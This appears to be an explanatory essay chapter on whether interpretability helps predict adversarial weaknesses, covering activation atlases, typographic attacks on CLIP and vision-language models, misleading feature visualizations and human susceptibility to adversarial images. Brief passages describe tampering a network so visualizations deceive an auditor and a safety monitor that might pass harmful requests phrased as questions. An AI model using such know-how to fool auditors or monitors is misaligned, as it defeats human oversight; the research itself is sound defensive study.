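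### A baseball and a shark

There is better evidence that people can name particular weaknesses. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped what InceptionV1 detects. They recorded the activations at one random position in each of a million photographs and arranged them so that similar activations were close together. They then divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an image that would produce that average. They also estimated which class each cell supported.

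To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues plotted each cell by how much more it supported one class than the other. When they compared "great white shark" with "grey whale", one cell on the shark side looked like a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. They predicted that adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale would change the network's answer to "great white shark", and it did. A larger baseball changed the answer to "baseball".

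The team tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two of every five images, or about half when the team chose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the attack did more than hide the original object. These changes are large and easy to see, so they fall outside the usual pixel limits, but they don't change the correct answer, as when a baseball is added next to a whale.

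Carter and colleagues acknowledge that patches an algorithm optimises directly work much more reliably. They also warn that many class comparisons reveal no weakness, and that they tested only one network. The map averages activations from ordinary photographs, so it cannot show combinations that occur only under attack.

The success rates are shares of images, not of predictions. To judge the method, we would also need to know how many predicted weaknesses were real and how many real weaknesses nobody predicted. For example, if a researcher lists 20 suspected weaknesses and confirms 8, 40% of the predictions were right. But if the model has 200 such weaknesses, the researcher has missed 96% of them.

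### Written labels and CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same idea in photographs, drawings and writing. One neuron, described in OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. These responses suggested that someone could fool CLIP by writing on an object or picture.

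The team tested this by adding a short text at eight fixed positions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They found some texts by looking for neurons sensitive to writing, and others by trying the names of all the ImageNet classes. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives these success rates for a classifier built on CLIP's features:

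| Text | Wrong answer | How the team found it | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Reading neurons | 95.4 |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Trying class names | 62.2 |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Reading neurons | 46.5 |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | Reading neurons | 36.4 |

The team had other clues besides the neurons. According to the article's contribution notes, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed these attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. Anyone who knew that CLIP could read might have tried writing "shark" on a picture. Examining neurons was more useful for finding indirect associations, such as the one between dollar signs and piggy banks.

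OpenAI could not find a neuron for San Francisco, or a simple combination of neurons, that explained why CLIP could often recognise photographs of the city. The neurons' descriptions also did not reveal CLIP's weakness against ordinary pixel attacks. *Pixels still beat text* reports that small pixel changes could very easily make CLIP mistake almost any CIFAR-10 class for another.

### Did the prediction hold for other models?

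In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested the written-label weakness on models whose neurons Goh and colleagues had not studied. They photographed objects beside sticky notes with misleading handwritten words, then had each model choose between the object and the word. Across 99 models that match images with text, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than when the writing was covered. One network design scored from 68% to 92% on the photographs with misleading words, depending on its training data set.

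The results for larger systems show the risk of judging a whole system by one of its parts. The LLaVA models all use the same CLIP image encoder, which scored 33.9% by itself. It scored 58.0% when combined with a 13-billion-parameter language model and 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 96.8%. Studying only the encoder would have correctly shown that writing could mislead it, but not how often the complete system would fail.

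### Finding the parts that read

Later work traced the weakness to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which positions in the image to take information from. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added text to 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to the text. A few heads in the second half of the network attended to it noticeably more than the others. Shifting these heads' attention away from the image weakened the attacks, and shifting it towards the image strengthened them, so the heads helped to cause the errors.

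Hufe and colleagues then switched off the most important heads, no more than about a tenth of the total. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points on a version of ImageNet with misleading labels and fell by less than one point on unaltered photographs.

An interpretability score can find these heads without labelled examples. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a sparse dictionary of features for each head. They scored each feature by how similar CLIP finds the images that activate it:

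clarity = average cosine similarity between all pairs of activating images

A feature for Siamese cats has high clarity because its images look alike. A feature for a printed word has low clarity, because the word can appear on a camera, a sign or a book. Liu and colleagues suppressed the heads with unusually low average clarity and tested five CLIP models on three sets of photographs with misleading labels. The average percentages of correct answers were:

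| Method | Unaltered | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Suppressing low-clarity heads | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Suppressing them only when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

This is good evidence that a score based on concepts can predict which parts of a model make it vulnerable. But a head with low clarity can still be easy to understand. "Reads printed words" is a clear description of these heads, and reading printed words is what makes them exploitable. Researchers had known about this weakness for years, so the score only helped to locate a known problem.

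The tests used existing sets of attacked photographs. An attacker who knew about the repair might find writing that other heads still respond to, or change pixels instead. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar repair also helps larger systems answer questions about images that contain misleading text.

### Starting from an attack, or from a planted fault

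Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, worked in the opposite direction from Carter and colleagues. They first ran an attack through an image generator, so that it changed visible features instead of individual pixels, and then studied the resulting images to guess which features the classifier wrongly associated with a class. To test a guess, they pasted an ordinary picture of the suspected feature into another photograph and checked whether the classifier gave the predicted wrong answer.

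An optimised image may contain faint patterns that fool the classifier regardless of what a person sees in it, so pasting in an ordinary photograph of the same thing is an important check. If the photograph also fools the classifier, the person has probably identified the right cause. This method does not require a map of the whole network, but it can reveal only weaknesses that the first attack finds.

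None of these studies could count the weaknesses they missed, because nobody has a full list of a real network's weaknesses. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) addresses this by planting faults in a network and testing whether interpretability tools help people find them. If people using a tool find six of ten planted faults, they have missed 40%.

That figure might not apply to faults that arise naturally. People usually design faults they can describe, such as a particular object that triggers a wrong answer. A tool could find all of these and still miss faint patterns or interference between features. Stevinson and colleagues predicted attacks from such interference without needing to understand what the features meant.

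### Predictions about language models

Researchers can make similar predictions about language models. They look for a feature that seems to affect an answer, predict how the answer will change if the feature becomes stronger or weaker, and change the activations to check. A successful test shows that the feature influences the answer, but not that outsiders can exploit it, because most users can change only the text they send. Researchers still need to find a prompt that has the same effect.

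A feature with two meanings isn't always a weakness. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap described promoted the right word for both of its topics, whereas InceptionV1's detector caused errors because its two meanings required different answers.

Reading features can also expose a weakness in a monitor before anyone attacks it. Smith and colleagues found that only the harmless prompts in their training data contained questions. They could have predicted from this pattern that a monitor might let through a harmful request phrased as a question. They sensibly removed the pattern first, so they did not measure how often such a request would have succeeded.

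## Safer features or more familiar ones

When people say they understand a model's features, they often mean that the features look right. A picture of pointed ears next to the answer "cat" is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about whether an attack would work.

### Four properties that can come apart

A picture or description of a feature is familiar if people recognise something in it that they would use themselves, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone can change the answer. A feature is stable if no permitted attack can change it much.

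Any one of these can occur without the other three, as in these cases from an imaginary classifier of cats and dogs:

| Case | Familiar | Faithful | Relied on | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picture of ears, shown for a unit that detects a faint pattern and doesn't affect the answer | Yes | No | No | No |
| A correct formula for that same unit | No | Yes | No | No |
| A faint pattern that decides the answer, shown as the wrong patch of static | No | No | Yes | No |
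| A detector of large barcodes that doesn't affect the answer, shown as the wrong patch of static | No | No | No | Yes |

Robust accuracy depends directly on only the last two columns. An attacker can't change an answer that depends only on features the attacker can't change, even if nobody recognises those features.

Now imagine a classifier with two features, each of which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs on every ordinary photograph. Feature e detects ears and whiskers, which the permitted attack can't alter. Feature p detects a faint pattern, which the attack can reverse. The classifier answers "cat" if

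0.1e + p

is positive, and its developers display only e.

The display and the answers would agree on every one of a million photographs. But if an attacker reverses p in a picture of a cat, the score falls from 1.1 to −0.9 and the answer becomes "dog", while the display still shows a cat's ears. The display is familiar and describes e correctly, but it leaves out p, the feature that decides the answer. Changing e alone would reveal this, because the score would only fall to 0.9 and the answer would stay "cat". If the weights were swapped, making the score e + 0.1p, the display would look the same and the attack would fail.

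### Pictures that show the wrong thing

An image generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible is called a feature visualization. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which these images are misleading. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from generated images. The circuit's output copies a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and a unit that responds to donuts when it is a generated image. The visualization therefore shows a donut, although the output does not respond to donuts in photographs. When they did this for every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

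They also made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture, without changing its accuracy, by adding units that stay inactive on natural images and activate only during visualization.

Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network, such as a company that wants to hide something from an auditor, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. If a generated picture of a cat shows how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the network, the units activated by generated pictures were no more similar to those activated by photographs of the same class than the units activated by photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing can show a cat without a photograph's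 textures, but the mismatch extended to layers that researchers had described as detecting parts of objects.

Mathematics also limits what we can learn from such pictures. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know exactly which images produce the two extremes. On any other image, the activation could be almost anything in between. Guessing 0.5 every time is never wrong by more than 0.5, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that no way of interpreting the two extreme images guarantees a smaller error for neural networks in general. The pictures can still be useful in practice, because the proof only rules out a guarantee. Carter and colleagues got the idea for their baseball attack from similar images, then tested it on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

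Explanations based on concepts can also mislead if someone alters the example pictures that define a concept. The method of Kim and colleagues finds a direction for "striped" from a set of such pictures. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) changed these pictures by at most 8/255 per pixel so that the network represented them more like unrelated images. They didn't change the network or the photographs of zebras. In four layers of InceptionV1, the score for how much "striped" matters to "zebra" fell from between 0.66 and 0.90 to between 0.17 and 0.44. Random noise on the examples lowered it only to between 0.61 and 0.67.

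The attack also worked in reverse, making pictures of corgis look important for recognising honeycombs, and it carried over to networks of other designs. An attacker would need access to the example pictures, but many people may reuse the same set, so one change could affect many explanations. The network still relied on stripes as much as before and the concept kept its familiar name, but the explanation had become less faithful.

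### The argument from human robustness

Even if pictures can mislead, there is reason to expect familiar features to be safer. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, argue that people recognise things by features they can understand, such as the strokes of a handwritten digit. Slightly changing a few pixels hardly affects the strokes, so people resist adversarial attacks. A model that relied on the same features should resist them too.

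By their definition, a person can interpret a model on a given input if every step of the model's processing closely matches a step in the person's own. If this were true for every image an attacker could produce, the model's answers would match the person's on all of them, so an attack that didn't fool the person wouldn't fool the model. But this conclusion requires only the final answers to match, and checking that on attacked images amounts to measuring robust accuracy. If the steps are known to match only on ordinary images, we can't conclude anything about attacked ones.

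Nobody can write down the steps a person uses to recognise a digit. Pan and Zhang acknowledge this, and note that someone may see a "4" by intuition without breaking it into strokes. That possibility makes it less certain that people's robustness comes from the strokes. Without a list of the steps, the researchers also couldn't apply their own definition directly. Instead, they showed a user what each neuron responded to and asked whether it matched a meaningful concept, which tests familiarity.

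They trained small networks one layer at a time, kept the neurons that the user approved, and retrained the rest. They compared the results with an ordinary network and with one trained to have sparse features but without a user's choices. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under projected gradient descent, on handwritten digits and on a version with coloured digits:

| Data | Training | No attack | Size 0.1 | Size 0.2 | Size 0.3 |
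|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 98.4 | 71.2 | 26.5 | 3.7 |
| | Sparse | 98.4 | 77.7 | 35.5 | 5.1 |
| | User-approved | 98.4 | 79.1 | 39.2 | 6.1 |
| Coloured digits | Ordinary | 98.5 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| | Sparse | 98.5 | 19.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| | User-approved | 98.6 | 32.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

On plain digits, sparsity accounts for most of the improvement at every attack size, and the user's choices add between 1 and 4 points. On coloured digits, the user's choices add 13 points under the weakest attack and almost nothing under the others. The gains are more consistent under a second type of attack, but those results provide less evidence about robust accuracy because the attack is much weaker. At size 0.1, it leaves the user-approved network 88.2% accurate on coloured digits.

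Even the 13 points may not come from the user's judgement, because the method also penalised new neurons for resembling the approved ones, which the sparse network's training did not do. Pan and Zhang could have tested this by repeating the procedure with a user who approved neurons at random.

### How well do people resist attacks?

The argument also depends on people being hard to fool. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a stage that mimics the eye's blurring to ten image networks, then made attacks that fooled all ten at once. They showed the altered images to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds each, followed by patterns that cut short visual processing, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The attacks changed pixel values by as much as 32/255, four times the usual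 limit.

People could have made errors just because the changes degraded the images, so the researchers also tested the same changes flipped upside down. Each person saw one or more of three groups of images, giving 91 combinations of person and group. In 61 of these, accuracy was lower with the attack than with the flipped changes. In another test, where neither of the two possible answers was correct, people chose the one the attack aimed for more often than chance.

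With unlimited time, people were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may be more robust because the brain has feedback connections that these networks lack, or that they may be just as vulnerable to attacks nobody knows how to make. Researchers can't compute a brain's gradients, so they can only show people attacks designed on other systems. Carlini and colleagues would consider such a test very weak if it were used on a machine.

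Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that these manipulations influence people even without a time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, for instance one changed to look more like a cat to networks and the other more like a truck. In some trials they were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their choices between the same two versions differed depending on the question, so they weren't just choosing the clearer picture.

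With changes of 2/255, people chose the version that the networks predicted in 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to make the attack chose it in 85.3%. If each choice was either determined by the change or a coin toss, the change determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. People also made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to label single images, even at 16/255. So people are slightly sensitive to these changes, but rarely label an image differently because of them.

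*Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often guess the labels a network gives to more visible adversarial images. However, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that the agreement between people and networks was weak and fell to near chance after controlling for details such as the choice of images and answers. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial properties such as colour.

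Attacks made with a robust network influence people much more than attacks made with an ordinary one. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used ResNet-50 networks to alter photographs of animals, then asked people online to choose among nine classes after seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. When an adversarially trained network made changes with an L2 norm of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, where chance is 11%. Equally large changes from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in a photograph of the target class also had almost none. Results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

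These changes are larger than most adversarial attacks. A length of 30 equals changing every pixel value in these images by about 20/255, while an attack at the usual 8/255 has a length of at most 12. But 30 is still far less than the typical distance of 130 between two photographs, and people can ignore random noise of that length. So people, like models, seem to resist random noise better than attacks.

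Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robust network that had not been used to design the changes. People typically needed a change about twice as large to be misled as much as the network. So it is roughly true that people resist attacks at the usual limits, given the attacks researchers have been able to try, but they are not immune. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) used images on which a network is undecided between classes to make different people see different things, so human perception is not always a single standard.

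### Changes that a model ignores

Results with robust networks suggest that these networks share some of people's features. To match people fully, a network would also have to notice the changes that people notice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using metamers, which are different inputs that a system treats as the same. They started from random noise and changed it until a chosen layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a photograph. They then asked people which of 16 kinds of object the result showed.

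Metamers from early layers looked like the original photographs. For ordinary networks, people's accuracy on metamers from the last layers was close to chance, even though the networks still gave the right answer. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, while training with equally large random changes did not. But metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. The results were much the same for networks that recognise speech.

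Across 26 image networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.73. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image network. The two versions were about equally robust, but people recognised one version's metamers substantially better than the other's.

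The two tests can give different results because they detect opposite errors. An adversarial example changes the model's response to an image without changing what people recognise in it, while an unrecognisable metamer produces the same model response as the original image but no longer looks like the same thing to people. A robust classifier can therefore still label many images as "bird" when no person would see a bird in them.

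Passing the metamer test does not guarantee robustness either. A layer that copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers, but the layers after it could still be easy to fool. Robust training makes networks more like people in some respects, but a more human-like network is not necessarily more robust.

### A creature with different eyesight

Ilyas and colleagues used a story about the planet Erm to introduce their work on patterns that people can't see. Erm's inhabitants can see only small pixelated images, which mean nothing to them, and they learn to sort these images by any pattern that helps.

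Suppose a creature could see the faint patterns in a photograph as plainly as we see ears, but couldn't make out ears at all. It would recognise a cat in the input gradient of an ordinary network, which looks like static to us, but the gradient of an adversarially trained network would look meaningless to it. The creature would conclude that the ordinary network is the interpretable one.

Even if a different viewer found different features familiar, the ordinary network's robust accuracy would still be close to zero under our labels and the limit of 8/255. Being familiar to someone therefore can't be what makes a network robust.

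The creature wouldn't recognise everything that fools a network. Nakkiran's perturbations exploit bugs in a single network, and would probably look as meaningless to the creature as they do to us.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses this difference in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Some patterns people can't see may be real properties of the world, and others may be by-products of how networks process images, like lens flare in a photograph. Both could help with prediction. Buckner draws on Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald found before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", so the evidence alone doesn't explain why we prefer "green". W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped which properties seem natural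 to us, because noticing them helped our ancestors.

A creature with a different history could find other properties natural. But Quine's answer also gives some support to familiar features. Our ancestors had to recognise things in poor light and from different angles, so the features we find natural may be unusually stable under ordinary changes like these, though that doesn't guarantee they are stable against an attacker.

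### Is matching people what robustness means?

A creature that recognized animals by faint patterns in the pixels would object to a robustness test that lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. To the creature, such a change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the network is right to change its answer. The creature would choose a threat model that protects the faint patterns and lets the attacker redraw the ears. Under that threat model, a network that used only faint patterns would be robust, and one that used only ears would be easy to fool.

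This leads to the best reply on behalf of familiar features. Researchers choose limits such as 8/255 because people's answers stay the same within them. Let H(x) be the answer that people give when they can look at image x for as long as they like. If H(x) is the correct answer and H doesn't change within the limit, a model f is robust at x exactly when

f(x + δ) = H(x + δ) for every permitted δ

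Robustness then means agreeing with people on all the permitted images. A model that classified every image as people do would be robust by definition, and this would help explain why robust training makes gradients more familiar.

Using people's answers as the standard is largely right for labelling everyday photographs, because people are often the best judges of whether a picture shows a dog. But the formula concerns only answers, and a model can match people's answers on every permitted image while using features that nobody recognises. Nor does a familiar-looking visualisation of a model's features show that its answers will match people's.

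Taken literally, the reply also weakens the argument from human robustness. If the correct answer is always whatever people say, no attack can ever fool them. A picture of a dog that Gaziv and colleagues altered until people saw a cat would count as a picture of a cat. People would then resist attacks by definition, and their resistance wouldn't be evidence of which features make them robust. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an adversarial example as one that causes a mistake, whatever people say about it. In their experiment, the correct answer was the one people gave when they had plenty of time, so people in a hurry could be wrong.

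For some tasks, the correct answer doesn't depend on human judgment. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, which a model should get right even if most people wouldn't. Medical images can be similar. Suppose a laboratory test determines whether a tissue sample is cancerous, and doctors looking at slides are right 85% of the time. A model that used faint patterns they can't see might be right 95% of the time, and making it match the doctors would lower its accuracy by ten points. That could be worthwhile if someone might tamper with the slides. If the hospital can prevent tampering, the unfamiliar features may be better.
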